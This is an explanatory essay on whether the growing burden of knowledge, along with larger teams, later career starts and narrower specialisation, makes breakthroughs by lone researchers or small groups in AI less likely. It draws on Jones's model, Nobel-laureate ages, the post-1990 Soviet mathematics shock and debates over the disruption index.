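# Is the rising burden of knowledge making lone breakthroughs in AI less likely?

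## What the burden of knowledge is and what counts as a lone breakthrough

The burden of knowledge is the amount a researcher must learn before they can add something new to a field. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, named the idea and built a theory on it. He argued that the burden grows as science and technology advance, and that researchers respond by training longer, specializing more narrowly and relying more on colleagues. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* set out the theory, first in a draft (Jones, 2004) and then in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Jones, 2009).

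If he is right, discoveries by one person should become rarer with each generation. That matters for forecasts about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, because it affects whether one researcher or a handful could still take the decisive steps towards it, or whether only a large organisation could.

### How more knowledge leads to bigger teams

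Jones starts by observing that nobody is born at the knowledge frontier, the point in a field beyond which nothing is yet known. Anyone who hopes to stand on the shoulders of giants "must first climb up their backs", and the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates, but people do not learn any faster. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) quoted Einstein's 1932 remark that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". Newcomers can either study for longer or study less of the field. Those who study less of it keep having ideas that call for skills they lack, so they need partners.

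Suppose a project needs four areas of knowledge, and each takes two years to learn. One person can master all four in eight years and then work alone. If each area doubles in depth and takes four years to learn, that person needs sixteen years. Four specialists, each learning one area, can start twelve years sooner, though their combined study still adds up to sixteen years. Someone who stops after eight years now knows only two of the four areas and needs help with the rest.

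Jones's mathematical version places all knowledge on a circle. A researcher chooses to learn a stretch of it with breadth b, measured as a fraction of the circle. If knowledge everywhere has depth D, she must learn b × D, and her education costs (b × D)^ε, where ε is positive. She then gets ideas at random, each requiring expertise of some breadth k. When k is no larger than b, she can carry out the idea alone; Jones's example is a statistician with a new statistical method. When k is larger, she needs at least one partner, like an engineer with an idea for a new space shuttle. If we assume, for illustration, that ideas of every breadth are equally common, a researcher who knows a quarter of the circle can finish a quarter of her ideas alone. If depth doubles and she learns the same total amount, she knows an eighth of the circle and can finish an eighth of her ideas alone.

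This model assumes that researchers can form teams without any effort, which makes teams look better than they are, since real researchers have to find partners, persuade them and coordinate with them. The model also predicts that deeper fields should have narrower specialists and larger teams but not longer training, a result Jones himself calls surprising. People consider lifetime income when choosing a field, so a field that required extra years of training without extra pay would lose recruits. In equilibrium, its researchers narrow their expertise instead. The age at which people start work is therefore a poor guide to which of two fields has the heavier burden of knowledge.

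### Scarcer ideas, dearer research and crowded fields

The burden of knowledge is different from the claim that good ideas are running out, though people often confuse the two. The best-known measurement comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes as finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time just to hold growth in income per person constant. More than one cause could produce this fall in results per unit of effort. Wladawsky-Berger offers Jones's burden of knowledge as one candidate. Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, favours another, comparing innovators to miners who take the accessible ideas first and leave harder ones to their successors.

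*Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines the burden as a reason why new ideas inherently get harder to find. This definition combines two separate problems, the growing amount a researcher must learn and a shortage of good ideas left to discover. If a newcomer could magically acquire everything her field already knows, she should make discoveries as readily as her predecessors did if learning was the obstacle, but struggle like everybody else if the good ideas have gone. The difference matters for lone researchers because a shortage of ideas hurts teams as well as individuals, while a heavy burden of knowledge gives teams an advantage. Jones separates the two in his model, where the value of new knowledge can rise or fall whatever happens to the burden.

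The rising cost of research is a separate obstacle from the burden of knowledge. A better textbook would help with the burden of knowledge but would not make research any cheaper. Jones leaves physical capital out of his model, so it does not cover a researcher who knows how to train a large AI model but cannot pay for the computing power. Both obstacles favour big organisations, so they are easy to confuse in AI.

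Another explanation of falling productivity requires neither scarcer ideas nor deeper fields. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models a community of N researchers, each at some whole-number level of knowledge. Each researcher acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. She either innovates, raising her own level by one, or assimilates, copying the level of somebody ahead of her.

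In one version of the model, everyone can see who leads, so those at the front innovate and everyone else copies them. Just after an advance, only one researcher is at the front, and most of the actions that follow are other people catching up. In a community of N researchers, the front eventually moves at about √(2N/π) steps per unit of time. That is about 8 steps for 100 researchers and 80 for 10,000, so progress is only ten times faster with a hundred times as many people. Innovations fall from roughly 8% of all actions to 0.8%.

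In the other version, nobody knows who is ahead. Each researcher spends a fixed share of the time innovating and the rest picking colleagues at random and copying those who know more. Under the formulas that Nunn and colleagues derive, the best share of time to spend innovating is about 95% in a community of two and about 72% in an extremely large one. So researchers should spend more time absorbing other people's work as their community grows, even though each new step is as easy as the last.

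Nunn and colleagues say this complicates reading Bloom's figures as proof that ideas are harder to find. As in Jones's mechanism, learning crowds out discovery, but here the learning comes from having many busy contemporaries, whereas Jones attributes it to the amount of knowledge everyone inherits. The model is a limited guide to lone breakthroughs because it treats knowledge as a single line, so nobody can specialise, no step requires a partner, and a single person makes each advance. Nunn and colleagues think real knowledge branches like a tree, and they raise the possibility that a new piece may require older pieces from several domains. A model with that requirement would be much closer to Jones's.

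### Three tests for a lone breakthrough

A breakthrough is a result that changes what many later researchers do or what systems can do. It is a lone breakthrough if one person did the decisive work, even if that person relied on earlier work and tools, as everyone does. It is a small-group breakthrough if ten or fewer people did the decisive work.

Many people imagine a lone genius as someone who works alone and is also an outsider, without a senior position, a long record in the field or a post at a leading AI company. They are often vague about whether the genius made a method or a system. A method is a reusable technique, such as a network architecture (the arrangement of an AI model's internal parts) or a training algorithm. A system is a finished, trained AI model that people can use.

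The same event can pass some of these tests and fail others. A famous professor who makes a breakthrough alone is not an outsider. Three unknown students who devise a training algorithm are outsiders and a small group, but they may not have built anything the public can use.

In his 2026 talk, Jones described research showing that the further scientists and inventors move from their earlier work, the smaller their chance of a high-impact result. The penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. This applies most directly to outsiders who are established in another field, such as a physicist who wants to reform biology. It is weaker evidence about beginners, who have no earlier subject to leave.

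The microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, is a good case for the tests because Jones used it to motivate his theory. He called it "one person's inspiration, but four people's invention". Ted Hoff, an engineer at the chipmaker Intel, had the idea of modelling a new kind of circuit on a computer. He developed it with Stan Mazor and Masatoshi Shima, who worked on separate aspects of the architecture. But Hoff and Mazor did not know how to turn the architecture into a working chip, and the project lagged until they brought in Federico Faggin, who did.

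Other sources count the inventors differently. The National Inventors Hall of Fame's *Making the Microprocessor* credits Hoff, Faggin and Mazor, but not Shima. The Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Microprocessor?* lists all four, as a team of logic architects and silicon engineers working on an order from Busicom, a Japanese calculator manufacturer. Aspray (1997), in *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor*, also credits Tadashi Sasaki. *The Social Construction of the Microprocessor: A Japanese and American Story* describes how later retellings made the history simpler and more heroic, until Hoff alone got the credit.

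So the count runs from one to five people, depending on which part of the work one calls decisive. Aspray divides invention into conceptualisation, logical design, engineering, fabrication, capitalisation and marketing. Someone who cares only about conceptualisation will name Hoff, while someone who insists on capitalisation and marketing will have to count the people who financed and sold the invention. The usual lists all name a small group, though.

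The number of inventors also depends on which chip counts as the first microprocessor. Intel had working samples of its 4004 in January 1971, but Trinity College Dublin lists several other candidates. Lee Boysel designed one of them, the AL1, which worked by April 1969, and choosing it would give the microprocessor a single inventor. Ray Holt and Steve Geller designed another, the MP944, for the F-14 fighter aircraft. But the AL1 was available only within Boysel's company, and the public did not learn of the MP944 until 1998. A breakthrough has to change what many later people do. The MP944 can hardly have done so while it was secret, and it is doubtful that the AL1 did.

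None of the central figures at Intel looks much like an outsider. Hoff had a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford, according to Stanford Engineering's *Marcian "Ted" Hoff*. According to The Chip Letter's *Robert Noyce And The Road To El Dorado*, Faggin had already designed a computer for Olivetti and developed silicon-gate technology at Fairchild, another chipmaker. Intel, however, was very small when Hoff joined as its twelfth employee. People with strong credentials work at very small firms fairly often, and "outsider" describes them poorly even when the firm is an upstart.

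The distinction between methods and systems comes from AI but applies reasonably well to chips. The 4004 was a system, a finished product with 2,300 transistors that took four people to create. Silicon-gate technology was a method that engineers could use again in other chips, and The Chip Letter credits it to one man, Faggin.

That detail also complicates the lesson Jones drew. Silicon-gate technology was new, so Hoff was hardly missing a large body of long-accumulated knowledge. According to the history Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world knew how to take the next step. Hoff needed a partner, perhaps more because the know-how was scarce than because there was so much to learn.

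### The argument in five steps

Jones wrote about innovation in general. Extended to AI, his theory becomes an argument of five steps:

1. Knowledge accumulates, and researchers must learn it before they can add to it.
2. Researchers therefore start later and work in larger teams.
3. Breakthroughs by one person or a small group therefore become rarer.
4. Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI, follows the same pattern.
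5. Transformative AI will therefore come from a large organisation.

The first step is not necessarily true, because new ideas can replace or simplify old ones and leave the next generation with less to learn. Jones deliberately left open whether depth rises or falls as technology improves.

The second is well documented, and recent figures on team size agree with it. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) estimates that teams across six fields grew by about 37% between 2010 and 2022. It is less clear what this record proves about the burden. In Jones's model, education lengthens whenever growing markets make knowledge more valuable, so later starts alone are weak evidence of a growing burden. Specialisation and teamwork are better evidence, because in the model they increase only if the burden grows fast enough. However, expensive equipment could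 also enlarge teams.

Most of the difficulty lies between the second step and the third. The average team can grow while the results that matter keep coming from small ones, and a team that grows from one person to four is still small. Jones's model cannot settle this, because the size of an idea in it does not depend on the breadth of expertise the idea requires. "Rarer" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to share or number. If lone researchers go from making 20 of 100 breakthroughs to 30 of 300, their share halves but their number rises by half. The share helps predict who will make the next breakthrough, and the number helps predict whether a lone researcher will make one in the coming decade.

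The fourth step applies a pattern from science and invention in general to AI, where researchers may have less to learn before they reach the frontier, or where old knowledge may be discarded faster. The fifth step moves from teams to organisations, but four people who do the decisive work inside a company of thousands are still a small group. The conclusion could also be true even if every earlier step is false, because compute could cost so much that only a large organisation would be able to build transformative AI, however little its researchers had to learn.

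## Do discoverers get older and teams larger as knowledge grows?

Counting papers is a crude way to check that knowledge accumulates. *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (Jones 2010) reports that 941,000 journal articles were published worldwide in 2006, citing 4,372,000 different earlier ones. Yearly output had grown by an average of 5.5% a year since about 1960, which doubles it every 13 years. If a scientist has time to learn only a fixed number of papers while the literature grows by 5.5% a year, the share of it she can know shrinks at about the same rate. If she reads as much as her supervisor did 26 years earlier, she would know about a quarter as large a share.

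Paper counts exaggerate the burden, though. Many papers repeat one another or lead nowhere, and a textbook can condense the useful part of a thousand of them into a chapter. Between 1960 and 2006, the number of papers published each year grew roughly twelvefold, while the age at which future Nobel laureates finished their highest degree rose by about four years per century, or two years over the same period. Either newcomers do not need most of the new literature, or they learn a much smaller share of their field than their predecessors did.

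### Later starts

Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, asked whether great discoverers have become older. He recorded the ages at which 544 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics did their prize-winning work, which is usually long before the prize. He added 286 inventors whom technological almanacs credit with major breakthroughs. Nobel committees did not choose the inventors, so a trend that appears in both groups is unlikely to come from the committees' habits.

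The mean age at which laureates and inventors made their achievements rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Jones's separate estimates are 5.8 years for the laureates and 4.9 for the inventors. The inventors' estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.3 years, so the true rise could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to nine years. When he compares people in the same field who were born in the same country, both estimates are about eight years.

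These averages are a poor guide to any one laureate's age, because the year in which the work was done accounts for only about 3% of the variation. But a modest rise in an average can leave very few people at the young end of the range. Jones and another economist, Bruce Weinberg, found something similar among laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine, according to a summary by the Kellogg School of Management (2011). Before 1905, about two-thirds of the winners did their prize-winning work before they were 40, and about a fifth before they were 30. By 2000, great achievements before 30 had nearly disappeared in all three fields. Only 19% of those in physics came by the age of 40, and almost none in chemistry did.

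Jones estimates that about half of the rise in discoverers' ages comes from the aging of the scientific workforce, which would make discoverers older even if ability at each age had not changed. The other half comes from lower output early in the career. After adjusting for the ages of researchers, he finds that the age of peak productivity still rose by about eight years between 1900 and 2000, entirely because people in their twenties and early thirties achieve much less than they used to. Productivity beyond early middle age has not risen to compensate, so the productive part of a career has become shorter.

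The burden of knowledge can therefore explain at most about three of the six years. Extending the series to the present would require even more care, because the American scientific workforce has also aged for other reasons. The blog Nintil attributes most of the recent ageing to the large baby-boom generation and a smaller part to the end of compulsory retirement at 70 for American professors in 1994. That legal change can hardly have affected Jones's result, because his laureates did their work by 1998.

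Jones argues that young discoverers are missing because they are still in training. Three in four laureates who did their winning work before 1900 had a doctorate by the age of 25, compared with one in five of those who did it after 1980. To test whether training delays discovery, he used the two world wars, which interrupted young people's careers for reasons unrelated to science. The interrupted scientists finished their education unusually late and also made their discoveries unusually late. If great work simply came with maturity, they should still have made their discoveries at the usual age. Jones and Weinberg also found that age at doctorate and age at discovery tend to move together within a field, and that both fell in physics while quantum mechanics was new.

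The wars are good evidence that delays in training delay discovery, but they don't explain why training became longer. Universities may have added requirements that nobody needs for research, or young scientists may be waiting for jobs and funding. Funding is a serious worry in medical research, where young scientists have become less and less likely to win grants from the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency. Its former director Elias Zerhouni called this trend the most important challenge facing American science. Jones thinks longer training is partly a cause of the trend, because people who train for longer have less to show a grant committee at any given age.

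Patents help to separate the two possibilities, since an engineer at a company can file one without applying to a grant committee. Among 6,541 American patent holders, the average age at first patent was 31 and rose by 6.6 years per century, very close to the rate for Nobel laureates. However, Jones could observe it only from 1985 to 1999, when a rise at that rate would add only about one year. A general trend toward longer schooling would also delay engineers, whether or not the schooling taught them anything they needed.

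### How scientists' ideas change with age

Great achievements are rare, so a study of them leaves out nearly everything scientists do. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) instead followed whole careers, using the publication records of 3 million scientists between 1900 and 2020. They measured the novelty of a paper's ideas with the disruption index, which runs from -1 to +1 and is higher when more of the later work cites the paper without also citing its references. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance that a paper ranked in the most disruptive 5% fell with career age, the number of years since a scientist's first publication.

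This can be reconciled with Jones's finding that discoverers are getting older if people have their freshest ideas soon after they start, and they now start later. A scientist who publishes her first paper at 30 would then have her most original decade in her thirties, while her predecessor had his in his twenties. Jones notes that the loss from starting later is especially large if raw ability is greatest in youth. However, the two studies are only loosely comparable, because one paper in twenty meets Lin and colleagues' threshold, while Nobel-winning work is far rarer.

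Their result also fits poorly with a simple version of the burden of knowledge. If the time it takes to reach the frontier were all that held scientists back, a scientist twenty years into her career should be at her best, because she has reached it and keeps learning. Instead, her chance of writing a disruptive paper declines, which suggests another obstacle. Lin and colleagues think it is attachment to the ideas scientists learned in training. They found that the reference a scientist cites most often tends to date from early in that scientist's career. Scientists who move between fields are more likely to rely on recent work, and their originality declines less. Late in their careers, these generalists are about as likely to write a disruptive paper as specialists are at the beginning of theirs. Moving between fields may help scientists stay original, but scientists with unusual ideas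 may also be more likely to move.

### Narrower expertise

Specialisation is a better test of Jones's theory than later starts. *The Death of Renaissance Scientist* (Risha, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sorted the papers of 2.3 million scientists into 292 research fields, such as molecular biology and discrete mathematics. It counted scientists as specialists if at least half of their papers were in one field, and as generalists otherwise. Generalists made up about 55% of scientists in the 1960s and about 40% in the 2010s. Among scientists with ten or more papers, 82% never switched category, so the share of generalists probably fell more because each generation was narrower than the last than because individuals narrowed during their careers.

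The classification is rough, especially for people with few papers. Someone with three papers, two of them in the same field, counts as a specialist. *The Longevity of Innovation* uses a measure that handles differences in output better. It models the number of fields F in which a scientist has published as a power law of her number of papers N, F ∼ N^β, where a higher β means that she keeps entering new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72. Each time his number of papers doubled, his number of fields grew by about 65%. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23, so the same doubling adds about 17%. Lin and colleagues count the top quarter of scientists on this scale as generalists. They find that the share of generalists among new entrants fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines studied, most steeply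 in the natural sciences.

Both studies apply a modern list of fields to old papers, so a chemist of the 1920s may look versatile only because her subject has since split into five. But one person covering what five people now cover is close to what Jones means by a Renaissance man. The modern list would mislead only if the five parts were so small in the 1920s that covering them all didn't require much learning.

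Generalists also write a larger share of their papers alone. If their breadth lets them do this, the people best equipped to work alone are becoming rarer, as Jones's theory predicts. But a preference for independence could explain equally well why they work both alone and across fields.

### Bigger teams

Research teams have grown in almost every field. In the Web of Science, a database of journal articles, the average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, cite a count of the fields in which teams grew over the second half of the twentieth century: 170 of 171 in science and engineering, all 54 in the social sciences, and 24 of 27 in the arts and humanities.

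*The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (James, Rodriguez and Miller, 2025) found the same steady growth in more than 15 million papers from 1970 to 2010. The average journal paper had 3.8 authors, but a few enormous collaborations, one of them with 3,176 authors, raise that average. The median paper had three authors, and at least three-quarters of the papers had five or fewer. The shift away from lone authors has therefore been mainly toward small groups.

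James and colleagues also counted references, taking a longer list as a sign that a paper draws on more knowledge. Lists in journals grew steadily, as the burden of knowledge would predict, but those in conference papers stayed about the same length, and those in the journal *Science* became shorter after 1990. As James and colleagues suggest, space limits and editors' rules are a likelier cause of that decline than a drop in what researchers needed to know, so reference lists are a poor gauge of how much researchers must learn.

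Team papers also attract more citations than solo papers, and the advantage has grown. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the late 1950s a solo paper was more likely than a team paper to become one of the most cited, but by the late 1990s a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to collect at least 1,000 citations. Teams have more members who can cite their own work, but excluding self-citations usually reduces the advantage by only 5–10%. In economics, *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration* (Chen, Qiao and Zhang, 2025) covers nearly 500,000 publications and working papers since 1886 and finds that larger teams write a growing share of the highly cited ones.

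Mathematics is an exception to teams' growing citation advantage. Its team papers had 2.5 times as many citations as solo papers in the late 1950s, but 1.7 times as many in the late 1990s. The gains from larger teams also have a limit, since James and colleagues find that very large collaborations seldom produce the highest-impact papers.

These comparisons count citations per paper rather than per researcher. If a paper by four people gets twice the citations of a paper by one, it has half as many citations per author. Working as a team may still be worthwhile if each of the four was working on several papers at once. Promising ideas can also attract partners, and able scientists receive more offers to collaborate, so some of the teams' advantage may come from who joins them and what they work on. Citations help predict who will write the next famous paper, but they are much less useful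 for judging whether four scientists would discover more together or apart.

### Other reasons for teams to grow

Teamwork became more common even in fields where hardly anyone needed a machine that one person could not run. Teams wrote 17.5% of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000, and their share of mathematics papers rose from 19% to 57%. Expensive equipment is an obvious alternative to the burden of knowledge as an explanation for teamwork, since a hundred physicists may have to share one particle accelerator, but it cannot explain the increase in these two fields.

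Authorship customs may also have loosened, so that a technician or student whom a scientist would once have thanked in a footnote now appears as an author. Patents offer a check, because the law determines who should be named as an inventor. The average American patent had 1.7 inventors in 1975 and 2.3 in 2000, growth of about 1.2% a year, and the number rose in all 36 categories of technology. Authors per paper in science and engineering grew by about 1.4% a year between 1955 and 2000. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it makes looser customs unlikely to be the main cause of the growth in authors per paper.

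Pressure to publish works in a similar way. Two academics who would each have written one paper alone can write two together, and each then has two to list when applying for promotion. They also spread the risk that one project fails. The evidence from patents weakens this explanation somewhat, since most company engineers are not trying to get tenure. But some employers reward staff for patents, which creates a milder version of the same incentive.

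Cheaper travel, telephone calls and e-mail make it easier to work with someone far away, and may well have helped teams grow since 2000, but they explain the earlier growth poorly. Teams in science were already growing in the 1950s and 1960s, long before e-mail. Economics provides stronger evidence. Economists wrote with more and more co-authors through the twentieth century, yet Chen and colleagues find that collaboration between institutions declined over that period and increased only in the twenty-first century. If cheaper communication had driven the earlier growth, collaboration between distant partners should have grown the most.

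They also find that collaboration between economists with different levels of experience stayed stable. This is evidence against the idea that professors enlarged their teams mainly by adding students' names to papers.

Funders may also have encouraged teams. Risha and colleagues describe agencies that promote large, diverse groups in the hope of solving problems that cross fields. Such programmes may reinforce the trend, but they do not easily explain why teams have also grown on company patents, or why the growth appears in nearly every field at once.

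None of this shows that knowledge is the cause. Over the past century, the numbers of papers, scientists and grants grew along with team size, and telephones improved. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes by looking at the trend alone. That would take a jump in knowledge in some fields but not others, on a date the researchers did not choose, without a matching jump in the other factors.

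### Soviet mathematics after 1990

The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to that. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but they worked largely cut off from mathematicians elsewhere. They needed official permission to travel, publish abroad and even read foreign journals, and few Western mathematicians could read Russian. Around 1990 the restrictions ended and decades of results came out. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. Then a Soviet mathematician named Reshetikhin told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

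Agrawal and colleagues saw that this release was much larger in some parts of mathematics than in others. They used a ranking of 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers between 1984 and 1989. The top subfields, which they call Soviet-rich, were integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations. The bottom, Soviet-poor subfields were geometry, manifolds, and commutative rings and algebras. They then compared team sizes in the two groups in the twenty years before and after 1990, using 133,497 papers. They excluded every paper with a Soviet author, so that Western mathematicians teaming up with newly available Soviet colleagues could not produce the result.

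| Subfields | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-poor | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, as one would expect if e-mail, publishing pressure and looser authorship standards affected all of mathematics. The 23% growth in the Soviet-poor subfields provides an estimate of how much teams would have grown anyway. With the same growth, the Soviet-rich subfields would have reached about 1.65 authors per paper. They reached 1.78, which is 8% higher, or roughly one additional author for every eight papers. A regression that adjusts for differences between subfields and between years gives the same 8%.

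The timing also fits, since the gap between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990 and then began to widen. If mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields had merely been quicker to use e-mail, the gap should have opened earlier, because academics began using e-mail in the 1980s. The difference became statistically significant about eight years after 1990 and kept growing for the remaining twelve years. A slow response is plausible if much of the adjustment comes from newcomers who choose narrower training, but it also leaves more time for something else to have widened the gap.

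Agrawal and colleagues looked for signs that mathematicians were absorbing Soviet work. They sampled 1,012 papers that non-Soviet authors published in leading journals in the years around the collapse. References to Soviet journals rose by about 0.4 more per paper in the Soviet-rich subfields than in the Soviet-poor ones. The increase was concentrated in papers with larger teams, which links the additional co-authors to the new knowledge.

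Specialisation increased too. The number of research topics an author had published on in the previous five years fell by 7% more in the Soviet-rich subfields, and by 6% more among authors five years into their careers. But when Agrawal and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, the additional fall was only about 1%. Established mathematicians barely changed their habits, so most of the narrowing came from changes in who was publishing. This fits Jones's theory, in which people choose their breadth of expertise at the start of their careers.

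Competition could also explain this result, because the Soviet collapse let mathematicians emigrate as well as making their work more available abroad. Borjas and Doran (2012) studied the large number who arrived in the United States after 1992. American mathematicians whose work overlapped with theirs became less productive, moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing actively, and were less likely to write an outstanding paper. If jobs and journal space became scarce in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians were strong, the people who remained may have formed teams to spread their risks. The departures alone could also have changed the mix of generalists and specialists.

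Agrawal and colleagues tried to separate the effect of knowledge from that of competition by looking at Japan, which was strong in mathematics and had no documented influx of Soviet mathematicians. They repeated the comparison using only papers in Japanese journals and again found that teams grew more in the Soviet-rich subfields, by about 7%. The figure was about 10% in the more local journals, which do not appear in international rankings. This makes competition for jobs a less likely cause but does not rule it out, since mathematicians compete for posts and journal space across borders. Agrawal and colleagues accept that changes in the job market may have played a part.

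The choice of subfields is another weakness. All three Soviet-rich subfields belong to analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus, while the Soviet-poor ones belong to geometry and algebra. Physicists and engineers also use partial differential equations, so if they worked more with mathematicians after 1990, or if anything else encouraged teamwork in analysis, it would look like an effect of Soviet knowledge. When Agrawal and colleagues compare the top three subfields with all the others, the effect falls to about 5%, and with the top five or top ten it is about 4%. When they use each subfield's exact rank instead, the result is no longer statistically significant, though it is in the Japanese journals. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but 8% is probably a high estimate.

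Agrawal and colleagues roughly estimate how much the burden of knowledge matters. Teams in the Soviet-rich subfields grew by 33%, and the additional growth due to the shock was 8%, or about 24% of the total. The calculation assumes that growing knowledge had no effect on the Soviet-poor subfields, which would make 24% a minimum, but they don't call it one because it depends on too many other assumptions. Researchers may cope more easily with knowledge that arrives gradually than with decades of it arriving at once, in which case the shock would overstate the ordinary effect. Mathematics also has unusually small teams and little equipment. In a field such as experimental physics, where accelerators account for much of the growth in team size, the share due to knowledge could be lower.

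Mathematicians faced with a sudden mass of unfamiliar results collaborated more, but usually with only one other person. Even after the shock, the average paper in the Soviet-rich subfields had fewer than two authors.

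## Do small teams still do the work that changes a field?

Teams now write most papers, but people working alone could still supply most of a field's new directions. Citation counts cannot show whether they do, because scientists cite a paper that improves an established technique as readily as one that replaces it. To test whether breakthroughs by one person or a small group have become rarer, researchers usually use the disruption index, a measure that separates the two kinds of paper.

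### How to calculate the disruption index

Take one paper and sort the later papers connected to it into three piles. Let a be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then:

disruption index = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Suppose 60 later papers cite the paper but none of its references, 20 cite the paper and at least one of its references, and 20 cite only the references. The index is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all 100 cited the paper without its references, as though it had made earlier work unnecessary, and −1 if all 100 cited both, as is typical when a paper develops earlier work.

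The third number, c, appears only in the denominator, but a large c can pull the index close to zero. If c is 920 instead of 20, perhaps because the paper cites a very famous article, the index drops from 0.4 to 0.04, even though the same papers cite it in the same way. A longer reference list can also lower the index by moving papers from a to b. If the paper had cited one more article, and ten of the 60 happened to cite that article too, a would be 50, b would be 30 and the index would be 0.2. Most arguments about the index concern these two effects.

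Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the index measures how far a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. A paper can therefore score highly by displacing work that few people used.

### The case that small teams disrupt

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and reached the conclusion stated in the title. In their 2017 draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which covers somewhat fewer works, they found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most-cited 5% of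 papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. The software result is weaker evidence because 69% of the projects had the highest possible score.

Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations show what the index measures. Per Bak and his co-authors proposed a theory called self-organised criticality, and most later authors cited their paper without citing its predecessors. Davis and colleagues made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that forms at extremely low temperatures, from sodium atoms. Their work won a share of a Nobel Prize, but later authors almost always cited it together with its predecessors.

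Some of the difference between small and large teams comes from the kind of work they do, since one person can write a review article but can't run a huge experiment. But Wu and colleagues also compared each scientist's work across teams of different sizes, adjusting for topic, and nearly two-thirds of the difference remained. That makes differences in talent an unlikely explanation. It doesn't prove that small teams cause disruption, because a scientist may pursue her oddest ideas alone and take the safer ones to a group.

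Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and they waited longer for recognition. Building on neglected ideas may be one way around the burden of knowledge, because it leaves a researcher with fewer recent papers to master than working in the most crowded areas of current research. But small size alone is not enough. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones.

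The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The database covered only journals, so the result is weak evidence about AI.

### The dispute over reference lists

Large teams tend to cite more references, so their scores on the disruption index may be lower even when their work is just as original. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) showed that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

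*PNAS*, an American journal, provided a convenient test because it let authors choose between its ordinary format and a longer, online-only one, and its editors handled both in the same way. The longer articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the ordinary ones, and scored slightly closer to zero. The difference in references accounted for all of the difference in scores.

Petersen and colleagues then analysed about 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for references, citations and year. With these adjustments, disruption rose very slightly with team size, whereas Wu and colleagues had found that it fell. Papers with 25 authors scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers with two. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random 25-author paper would score higher than a random two-author paper about 52.5% of the time. The original effect looked big partly because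 Wu and colleagues mostly ranked papers by percentile. Nearly all papers score so close to zero that a trivial difference in score can move a paper past millions of others in the ranking.

In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Wu and two new co-authors respond that larger teams still score lower on disruption after adjustments for reference length, citations and historical period (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They add that counting citations for only five years, as Petersen and colleagues did, can make larger teams look more disruptive, because small teams' work often takes a decade or more to have its effect.

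However, the length of the window probably isn't the main issue. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) tried windows from two to thirty years on papers published before 1990, and the ordinary index fell with team size at every one. When they randomly deleted references from the teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo authors, the index rose with team size at every window.

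Deleting references at random is a crude way to simulate a shorter reference list. An author who could keep only ten of thirty references would keep the essential ones, but a random cut would remove the most important predecessor two times in three. Later papers that cite both that predecessor and the team's paper would then seem to cite only the team's paper, and its score would rise even though the work itself hadn't changed. Huang and Xie accept that the deletion changes which references remain as well as how many, and they present it as a diagnosis of the index rather than an estimate of cause and effect.

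They also propose a new index, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index is also much better at identifying famous work. Given one Nobel-winning paper and one ordinary paper at random, it ranks the Nobel paper higher 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index. For papers that won Test of Time awards, which honour influential older work in computer science, the old index's figure is 55%, barely better than chance.

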